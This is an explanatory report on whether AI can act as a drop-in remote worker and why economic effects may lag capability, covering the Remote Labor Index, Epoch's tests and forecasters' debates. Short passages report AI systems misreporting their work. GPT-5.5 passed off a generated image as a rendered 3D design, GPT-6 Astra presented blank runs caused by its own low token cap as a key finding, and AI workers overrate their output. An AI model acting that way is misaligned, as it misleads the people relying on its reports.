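# AI as a drop-in remote worker, and whether economic change will lag behind AI capability

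## Capability, adoption and diffusion: what the dispute is about

In 2026 AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Yet most respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey of firms on AI reported no effect on operating profit.

Researchers and commentators disagree about what explains that gap and how long it will last. Much of the disagreement is about the drop-in remote worker, an AI that can take over a job done at a computer without the employer redesigning the work around it. Nobody has yet clearly built one. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI companies would have something close to one by about the end of 2027. Some of his critics think the economy will need decades to absorb even very capable AI. Others think firms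 are slow to use AI because it still cannot do what their employees do.

### The terms

Capability is what an AI system can do when it has the task, the tools and the information it needs. If a model can correctly match a client's bank statements to the ledger when given both, it has that capability even if no bookkeeper ever uses it. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to start using a technology. A small bookkeeping office adopts the model when its owner pays for a subscription. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, including how heavily each adopter uses it. The model diffuses as other offices subscribe and as staff who had tried it once begin to use it for every client's books. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability existing and its effects appearing in output, jobs or productivity. If a model could match accounts in 2026 and bookkeeping became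 noticeably cheaper in 2031, the lag would be five years.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor describe two stages that come before adoption. The first is invention, the development of new AI methods such as large language models. The second is innovation, which turns a method into a product people can use. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so years of rapid invention could pass with little change in the daily work of a bookkeeping office.

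In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also object to counting availability as diffusion. An AI company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Yet almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They also cite medicine, where most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

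A task is one piece of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks plus responsibility for the result. Matching a bank statement to the accounts is a task. The bookkeeper's job also includes chasing missing receipts, calming clients and answering for the figures if the tax office questions them. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal. If asked to close the month's books, a plain chatbot explains how to do it, while an agent opens the accounting program, downloads the statements, enters the figures and emails the client about a missing invoice.

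Economists call a technology general-purpose when most industries use it and it prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. It lit offices, drove machinery, and later made computers possible. Almost everyone in this dispute considers AI a general-purpose technology, but they disagree about whether it must therefore spread at the same speed as earlier ones.

The boundary between capability and diffusion is less clear than these definitions suggest. Much of what a bookkeeper knows about a client is unwritten, such as which supplier always invoices late and whom to call about it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such knowledge as an external limit on AI products, because developers have to learn it sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats it as a shortcoming of the AI, because a human newcomer would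 learn it on the job and current models have no robust way to do so. Two people can agree on everything that happens in the office and still disagree about whether the AI lacks an ability or the office has yet to adapt. Some but not all of the dispute is about where to draw this boundary.

### How much of the economy is remote knowledge work

Remote knowledge work takes in and produces information, so a person with a computer and an internet connection can do all of it from anywhere. Examples include drafting contracts, writing software and preparing budgets. The amount of such work in the economy sets a rough upper limit on the jobs that a drop-in remote worker could take over entirely, since software cannot do physical tasks such as laying bricks or changing a wound dressing.

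The standard estimate dates from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the question was how many people could keep working under lockdown. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, the University of Chicago economists Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes almost 1,000 occupations through surveys. The typical occupation had about 25 respondents per question. Dingel and Neiman used the answers to define fifteen conditions, and classified an occupation as impossible to do from home if it met any of them. For example, they ruled out an occupation if its average member used email less than once a month, if most of its members worked outdoors every day, or if handling objects, operating vehicles or working directly with the public was very important to it. They counted all other occupations as work that people could do entirely from home.

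Dingel and Neiman then matched the surviving occupations to official figures on employment and pay. They found that 37% of US jobs could move home, and that those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages, on the assumption that every occupation involves the same hours. The split between occupations is sharp:

| Occupation group | Share of jobs that people could do entirely from home |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 100% |
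| Education, training and library work | 98% |
| Law | 97% |
| Business and financial operations | 88% |
| Management | 87% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% |
| Architecture and engineering | 61% |
| Sales | 28% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5% |
| Construction | 0% |

As a check, the two researchers each sorted the occupations by hand as well. They agreed in about 85% of cases, and their averaged scores closely matched the survey-based sorting but classified slightly fewer jobs as possible to do from home.

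Dingel and Neiman present 37% as an upper bound, because their conditions cover only what plainly rules out working from home and ignore much that would merely make it awkward. For example, their method classes 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which made sense in the spring of 2020 but would seem odd in most other years. Reclassifying all teachers as unable to work from home lowers the total by about six percentage points, to roughly 31%. Actual home working before the pandemic was far below either figure. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day.

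The estimate is also a weak measure of what AI might reach because it counts whole jobs, not tasks. A nurse's job fails the test, but writing up patient notes is computer work that an AI could take over. So 37% can be too high for whole jobs and still leave out a good deal of work that software could do. A share of jobs also does not translate directly into a share of output. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home*, a column on the same research, the two economists caution that jobs that can be done at home and jobs that cannot probably depend on each other. An insurer's claims handlers, for example, need someone to inspect the flooded kitchen.

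The share of jobs that can be done from home also varies between countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other economies and found that the share was below a quarter in Mexico and Turkey but above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. They used American descriptions of each occupation, so the figures for poorer countries are rougher. If remote AI workers arrive, a larger share of jobs will be exposed to them in rich economies than in poor ones.

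### Four positions

Aschenbrenner expects an AI that works like a remote colleague to be far easier to put to use than earlier models. Firms may still be struggling to fit those models into their routines when it arrives, so the gain in economic value could come somewhat suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In May 2026 they repeated in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their case on jobs rests on the speed of diffusion (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismisses the diffusion lag as "cope", a comforting excuse for models that lack abilities human workers have. He had already written in June 2025 that missing abilities, not stodgy managers, were keeping the largest American companies from rebuilding their work around AI (Dwarkesh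 Podcast, 2025). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that he expects AI to spread faster than any previous technology. He added that "it still has its limits" (Founderboat, *Dario Amodei CEO Anthropic*, 2026), and gave the example that years could pass between an AI becoming capable of finding cures and everyone being cured.

The sceptics dispute different claims. Patel is sceptical about current models, but he agrees with Aschenbrenner that if an AI really could learn and work like a person, companies would take it on very quickly. He disagrees about the date, and in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he puts such an AI a decade or two away. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that companies would adopt it that quickly. In their guide they write that neither a breakthrough announced tomorrow nor a disappointing new model should change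 anyone's opinion of their view, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. News about capability could therefore change Patel's position a great deal without changing theirs.

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman comes close to the root of this dispute in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an explainer on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He notes that people had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies. Someone who expects rapid change can reply that AI is flexible enough to adapt to existing jobs, which would make the history of slow restructuring a poor guide. Newman offers this as a reply others might make, without claiming to know whether it is right.

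### Why the answer matters

The main practical question in this dispute is how much warning people will get. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Teddy Tawil (2026) groups forecasters by how soon they expect AI to change work. The "alarmed" believe AI will replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, while the "patient" believe the change will take several decades or longer. Tawil attributes their disagreement largely to different views about how fast AI will progress and how strong the barriers to adoption are. A 25-year-old paralegal could lose the occupation before 35 if the alarmed are right, or see it change slowly over most of a career if the patient are.

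Governments face a similar problem, made harder because programmes take years to set up. Tawil recommends that they start now on measures that would help under any of the forecasts: better data on how AI affects work, and trials of applied training and of wage insurance, which replaces part of the income displaced workers lose when they have to accept lower pay. That seems sensible, but how far to go beyond trials depends on the speed of change. Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and a trial begun at the start of that period might not produce results until after most of the damage.

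Adoption statistics may be a poor early warning of sudden economic change. Aschenbrenner expects firms to get modest value from AI while it takes a lot of work to integrate, and much more once it doesn't. Even if that jump were close, he would expect a 2026 survey to find little effect on profits. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same result at the start of a transition lasting decades, and Patel would expect it from models that cannot yet learn a job. The gap between AI's capabilities and its effect on profits is real, but by itself it does little to distinguish the three accounts. Evidence that could distinguish them has to hold either capability or the obstacles to adoption constant, for example by testing whether AI can finish real paid work when no office routines stand in the way.

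The reason for slow adoption also affects how one judges AI itself. If Patel is right, low business use is evidence that models are weaker than they appear from their test results. If the delay comes from firms, the abilities already exist, and anyone who can use them without changing an organisation can do so today. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that this includes attackers, who do not have to wait for a company to redesign its workflows. For this reason, they argue separately about jobs and misuse, and do not offer slow diffusion as protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks.

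## What counts as a drop-in remote worker

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner described the drop-in remote worker as an agent that joins a company and goes through onboarding like any new hire. It messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software, and can work alone for weeks to complete a big project. He thought GPT-4, a leading model at the time, was already smart enough to do a good part of many people's jobs, but that a few fixable handicaps held it back. He called fixing them "unhobbling".

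### The three missing abilities

Aschenbrenner wanted three things fixed: onboarding, long stretches of work, and using a computer.

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart recruit who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team. A month later, the same recruit is quite useful. He expected long context windows to solve much of this onboarding problem. A context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that models learn very well within a window of a million tokens, which he compared to days or weeks of human reading. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a window that long when Aschenbrenner was writing. Progress since 2024 is probably harder to see in onboarding than in the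 other two abilities.

AI has improved most at working for long stretches. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week, so a week's thinking comes to 240,000 tokens and several months' to millions. In 2024, models lost coherence after a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thinking. Researchers now describe this ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is around 20 times longer than on the standard task suite of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI.

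Other kinds of project have grown too. In November 2026 the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model built a website covering the 35 major works on the syllabus, annotated the poems with Auden's own published comments, and had other AI agents check the facts. He thought this would have taken months of human work, and he found no major errors.

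Both examples suit an outsider with clear instructions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the Redwood post argued that the very long software tasks went well mainly because they are easy to split up and delegate, and expected weaker results on work that would be hard to hand to "a giant team of low-context humans". If that is right, an AI can do software work that would take a person months and still struggle with a two-day job that depends on knowing the client.

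Aschenbrenner thought using a computer was the most straightforward of the three. He compared ChatGPT in 2024 to a person in a sealed box whom you could only text, and he wanted models that could join video calls, read shared documents and work in ordinary apps. In February 2026, Amodei still named computer use as an obstacle to deployment, though he recalled scores on one test rising from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. Fable 5.2 is resourceful with software. Mollick gave it a small USB keyboard, and it read the code of the two apps that control the device and wrote six games for it, though there were no public instructions for doing so. This doesn't show whether it could use the same payroll screen every month without making a mistake.

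### The virtual professional

The idea is older than the phrase. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a "virtual professional" in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which tried to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Speaking to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described a "virtual human" that could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought such a system would be enough to make the economy double every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. A somewhat weaker system with a few superhuman strengths might have the same effect.

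Cotra needed this picture to estimate computing power. If the target is a worker roughly as capable as a person, the human brain offers a reference point. Her central estimate was that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. She guessed that an AI model would have to be about ten times larger, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then worked out how much computation it would take to train such a model and when a developer could afford it. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI, this gave a probability of about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050.

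Cotra defined her virtual worker by its output and cost, and how an employer would put it to work did not matter for her purposes. Aschenbrenner also described how his agent would join a firm. It would learn how the firm works and start using the existing software, so "drop-in" is a claim about the employer as much as about the AI. But his description omits price and speed, so it would include an agent that did a bookkeeper's job for three times the bookkeeper's salary, which no firm would want.

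### Six conditions

The phrase bundles together several conditions that can come apart. They are easier to see in a single job, such as the bookkeeper's:

| Condition | What it requires | How a bookkeeping AI could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | It works from the emails, files and conversations a person would get | Someone has to retype every receipt into a special form |
| Same tools | It uses the software the firm already has | The office has to replace its accounting program |
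| Comparable reliability | Its mistakes are about as rare and as costly as a competent employee's | Someone has to redo each reconciliation to find the errors |
| On-the-job learning | It gets lastingly better through experience and feedback | The owner explains the same late-paying client every month |
| Answerability | Someone other than the employer can answer for the results | The owner carries every loss from a wrong tax return |
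| No redesign | The firm changes no more than it would for a new hire | The owner splits the job up and gives the client calls to someone else |

Comparable reliability is a lower standard than it sounds, because real employees make mistakes. When a reader suggested that the risk of fines would stop people from using AI for their taxes, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that accountants at a prestigious firm had once left city tax off his return. But the kinds of errors matter as well as the number. A business owner knows roughly where a tired bookkeeper slips up, but has to learn where an AI does.

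Accountability is the one requirement that a better model cannot meet. A human employee can lose a bonus, a job or a licence. For an AI, the equivalent would have to come from an insurer, a contract with the supplier or a change in the law.

The last condition allows the changes a firm would make for any new employee, such as setting up accounts and permissions and using some of a manager's time. An AI fails the condition if the firm has to rearrange other people's work to accommodate it. This often happens because the AI has failed one of the other five conditions, for example when it can't take client calls and someone else has to.

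Another of Mollick's experiments shows how a system can get through part of this list. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service telling equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning, before the projects went out to bid. To produce the first issues, Fable read public agendas from 201 cities and counties. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before launch, partly because he worried that customers would pay for a poor product. Inputs and tools were not a major obstacle, but the system's reliability over months was unproven, and Mollick would have had to deal with any angry customers.

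### Neighbouring ideas

A chatbot responds only when asked. The user supplies the background, judges the answer and transfers it to wherever the work happens, so the user is still responsible for the job. "AI coworker" is a product category, and sellers can apply the label to any agent. Anthropic sells one called Cowork, and Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do because it has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews. New employees face some checks too, but companies don't usually hold a legal review of whether to employ people at all.

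The term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, describes breadth of ability. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by METR, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mollick uses a narrower test, whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He points out that most actual jobs also involve work away from the computer, so an AI could meet his definition and still be unable to take over a coworker's job. Many people use the term more loosely. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel where people predicted that AI would match the best human experts at everything within five years, but also expected it to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she pressed them, some replied that we "kind of already have AGI".

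A firm built around AI from the start, as Prebid Brief would have been, has no old routines to rearrange. Its founder can choose work that suits the AI, sell only what the AI does well, and do the few remaining human tasks himself. Such a firm might do very well with an AI that no established company could drop into an existing job. Its success would show that the AI is capable but wouldn't settle whether it is a drop-in remote worker.

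### Four cases

A freelancer hired for one project is the easiest human worker to replace. The freelancer barely has time to learn the client's habits, and the client already works by writing a brief, handing over some files and paying for the result, so nothing needs redesigning. Reliability is the main hurdle. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an AI rebuilt the website for one of Epoch's economic models. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's, and it had no mode for comparing different settings. A client who knew the model would have sent it back, but others might have missed the problems and paid. An AI that can do such projects reliably can replace freelancers on single contracts, which is valuable, but it falls short of the colleague Aschenbrenner described.

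A call-centre agent who follows a script has a long-term job, but it demands little more than the freelancer's project. The employer has already written down what to say, limited the tools to a screen or two and decided which calls go to a supervisor. In effect, the firm redesigned the job years ago so that workers would be easy to replace. An AI that handled the script as well as the agent would count as a drop-in remote worker for that job while still being far from AGI. Handling the script would not be enough to replace an agent whose main value lies in departing from it, for example after noticing that an elderly caller doesn't understand what she is agreeing to.

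An AI cannot replace a lawyer who must sign the work, because it cannot be held answerable for it. In American federal courts, an attorney signs each filing and can face penalties for what is in it. Even if an AI drafted every brief perfectly, the firm would still need a licensed person to read and sign each one, and careful reading is slow. The AI could therefore take over a junior lawyer's drafting but not the signing lawyer's job, a limit that no test of drafting skill would reveal.

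The fourth case is a video editor who has spent six months learning an employer's taste. The work uses digital inputs and ordinary software, and requires no licence. An equally skilled newcomer could still be worth less, because they don't yet know what this employer likes. Whether an AI could replace the editor depends on whether it can learn on the job, and the example comes from the main argument on that question.

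### Must the AI learn on the job?

Patel employs video editors, and he had tried to avoid hiring people for some of the simpler related work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. He gave them five out of ten for tidying up transcripts and picking clips to post. In his interview with Amodei eight months later, he gave AI seven out of ten for picking clips. He still hired people, because he couldn't help a model improve at the job as he could an employee.

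Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student plays until her first mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played. No one learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel grants that models do learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad until he had rewritten several paragraphs himself. They then improved, but the model had lost that understanding by the end of the session. He guessed that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

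Patel asked Amodei when an AI would match an editor six months into the job. Amodei replied that an AI with full control of a computer could watch earlier interviews, read the audience's reactions, review past edits and question Patel and his staff. He added that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because if reading the codebase gives the model what a new engineer needs six months to pick up, the model has done six months of learning by reading.

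Much therefore depends on how much of a job is recorded, and I think the video editor's job is better recorded than Patel's objection implies.

Pairing each published episode with its raw footage can give an AI many examples of what Patel keeps and cuts. But the files don't include his reasons, and without them an AI can lose what it has learned. Patel found that Claude Code would often reverse an improvement they had worked hard on, because its summary of the session left out why they had made it.

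Mowshowitz thinks users can fix much of this themselves. A programmer can write the reason in a code comment, as people already do for each other. Patel could supply a collection of past edits at the start of every session, and memory tools or light retraining could handle preferences like his. That seems plausible for tastes an employer can identify, but less convincing for things a good editor works out unprompted. Patel says his own editors improved by working things out that way.

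At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, six months of full-time thinking comes to about six million tokens, several times what a million-token context window holds. Patel doubted that windows would keep growing. He said that they had lengthened quickly up to 2023 but little since, and that people report worse results as a window fills up. Amodei called these engineering problems. He thought broad training and reading material in context might be enough without any further kind of learning, and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning as well within a year or two.

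Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, doubts that learning is the usual obstacle. In mid-2025 he thought AI failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as confusion, though he allowed that Patel's podcast work might be an exception. He suggests that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. AI training can imitate this, but models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn the same lesson. Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

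The forecasts differ less than the arguments behind them. Patel gives even odds that an AI will match an editor with six months on the job by 2032. Amodei's hunch in February 2026 was one to three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up the research needed to achieve it.

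In Mollick's recent Auden project, Fable 5.2's first version of the course was accurate but joyless, and its second was a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of poems without checking what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had noticed none of them itself, which fits Greenblatt's point about self-judgement. Mollick's supervision was the kind an employer gives a new editor in the first week. A single project can't show whether the corrections would carry over to the next one.

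## Tests of whether AI can complete remote work

Freelance projects are a good test of the rival explanations for slow adoption because the client doesn't have to change how it works. If AI does badly on them, slow-moving firms can't be the reason. In October 2025, the best system on the Remote Labor Index, the main test of this kind, completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%.

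### How the Remote Labor Index works

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 240 projects that human professionals have already finished. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and kept the 43 that suited a standard test. They advertised a job in each, hired 358 freelancers with an average of 89 earlier jobs, and paid them an average of $41 per project for samples of their past work. A few dozen projects came from elsewhere, including some that the researchers found online and used with the creator's permission. After removing incomplete or unsuitable projects, they had 240 left in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, game development and audio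 production. They keep 230 of these private so that AI developers can't train on them.

Each project has a written brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work. In one project, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the AI has to redesign a client's engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. It gets a reference photo and a specification table, and has to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

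Three human evaluators independently compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each rates it as worse than the professional's work, as good, or better, and the majority decides. They don't penalize the AI for flaws that the professional's work shares. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is rated as good or better, so six successes among 240 projects give 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but switched to one overall judgement because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

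The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, and the researchers rechecked every success. But agreement was easy in 2025, when much of the AI's work had obvious faults and an evaluation took about 11 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves. Now that two-fifths of projects pass, many more verdicts are probably close calls.

The automation rate also doesn't measure the share of freelance work that AI can do. The researchers left out content writing because AI could already handle many of those projects, which makes AI look worse than it is. They also left out work that involves talking to the client, work that needs a team, open-ended contracts, and projects such as search-engine optimisation whose results take time to appear. Those omissions probably make AI look better than it is, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

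### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best of the six AI systems in the October 2025 test, a general-purpose agent called Manus, completed six projects, worth $1,720 out of almost $144,000 for the whole set. The weakest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed two. Across all the systems, nearly half of the deliverables were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete. For example, one video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

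| Result | Best AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The correct score for Fable 5 is 15.8%, as given by the Center for AI Safety and the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1% in early July. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that was Fable 5's score on the 218 of 240 projects it had finished when American export controls interrupted the test. The two percentages correspond to 35 successes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently passed three of the remaining 22 projects.

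Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes the model's 41.3% score from Anthropic's published comparisons, which also give 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next-best models therefore completed about half as many projects as Fable 5.2.

Because the test has only 240 projects, small differences in score mean little. Scale Labs publishes no margin of error, but if we treat the projects as a random sample, a score of 41% could be off by about six percentage points in either direction. In July, Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and GPT-5.5 completed 15, a difference that could easily be luck. The jump from 38 projects to 99 is too large to be luck. The leading score has doubled roughly every three months, and one more doubling would take it above 80%. Hinchcliffe points out that this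 pace can't continue because the score has a ceiling.

### What else changed between the runs

Some of the rise up to July may have come from giving the systems more time and resources. In October 2025, an agent that operated a desktop computer had an hour per project by default, and no system spent more than $30 on one. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip where the work needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

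The July runs also paired each AI worker with a critic agent, because AI workers tend to overrate their own output. The critic opened the files, took screenshots, compared everything with the brief and sent the work back for changes until it was satisfied or the money ran out. This partly remedies the weak self-judgement that Greenblatt described.

The Center found that the critic improved results, but it deferred a careful study of how spending affects them. The best evidence that the model itself matters comes from within the July round, where Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of set-up, although Fable 5 had three times the dollar budget.

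This doesn't make the July scores unfair, since the October 2025 agents may have lacked the tools they needed. But a client who wants July's results has to pay for July's set-up, in which a worker and a critic go back and forth for up to a day, rather than for a chatbot subscription.

### Why AI judges overrated the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to try to replace it. The judge opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

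A bathroom renovation project shows how the AI judge overrated newer models. The client supplied a scanned plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the new bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from a 3D model. The 3D model itself was a misshapen block without surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect the geometry, and current agents, including the judge, are weakest at that kind of computer use. Newer models probably also produce work that looks better on the surface, which would explain why the judge overrated them but not their predecessors.

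A firm that hopes to have one AI check another's work could run into the same problem. For now a person has to do at least some of the checking, and that affects what a given automation rate is worth. Suppose a client with a $200 project tries an AI first and hires a freelancer if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds 41.3% of the time, the client saves an average of $83 in freelancer fees, so trying the AI is worthwhile if its attempt and the checking together cost less than that. At Fable 5's score in July, the average saving was $32, well below the $150 that a single run could cost. In October 2025 it was $5. A client who can't tell good work from bad can't count on saving anything at any of these rates.

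### Which projects still failed

In July, the Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work: the ring, the bathroom and an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. None would have passed as finished. The ring was far better than anything earlier models had made, but a close look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. All three were clearly better than older models' attempts, but the automation rate doesn't show improvement in work that still fails. The index therefore has a second measure, which ranks AI systems by comparing their work directly. On that scale, human professionals are at 1,000, and the systems of October 2025 scored between 411 and 509.

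On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time humans had needed for a project increased. Models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which can be quick for a skilled professional. On software tasks, by contrast, AI does worse as the work takes humans longer, which is why researchers can summarise a model's ability as a time horizon. A software time horizon of several days therefore does not mean that AI can do any remote job of that length.

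### Epoch's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI instead tests whether AI can replace its own employees. Its researcher Anson Ho made a first attempt in February 2026 with his own tasks, including the website rebuild described earlier, and the AI failed all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended this to work from across the organisation. Their Epoch Automation Reports cover five categories of task that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect of an employee's work. An AI's score is the share of rubric items it meets, and at 100% Epoch would be content to hand the task over.

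In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The items they met may have been the easy ones, so the score could overstate how close they were to replacing a worker. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a human had submitted it.

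GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows how an AI can complete most of the steps in a task and still produce a misleading result. Its task was to run a small trial on other AI models. It set too low a token budget (a cap on how much text each model could produce), and in 22% of the runs the model under test returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra treated these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have raised the cap and started again.

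An error like this can greatly distort the results. Suppose a model would get 90% of the questions right if it had enough room to answer. If 22% of its runs come back blank and are scored as wrong, and the blanks fall evenly across easy and hard questions, its measured score drops to about 70%. The charts would look fine and the prose could be clear, so a manager would have to check the raw results to see the problem, and would save little time as a result.

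The design task went wrong more visibly. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The result was cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple chart from the same request. In general, the models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

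In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in November. None met the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Under the scoring that Epoch described in October, an AI has to satisfy the whole rubric to meet that standard, so it can fail because of a few items that call for judgement. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises professional outputs that match industry standards. Both claims could be true, because a document can look like a professional's and still rest on a mistake that the employer would not accept.

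Before publishing the October scores, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. A test that drops tasks once AI has mastered them will keep producing low scores even as AI improves. The list of dropped tasks may therefore be more useful than the average score for judging how fast Epoch's work is changing.

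### Tests of narrower skills

AI did much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, than on the Remote Labor Index at about the same time. Mazeika and colleagues summarise GDPval's 2025 results as near parity between AI and humans on tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. On their own index, AI scored 2.5%. The two results are compatible because GDPval covers separate tasks, while the index covers whole projects, many of them in video, sound or 3D. The index also leaves out most of the writing that AI was already good at. Mazeika and colleagues think GDPval shows that AI could help many workers, but not whether it could deliver a project alone.

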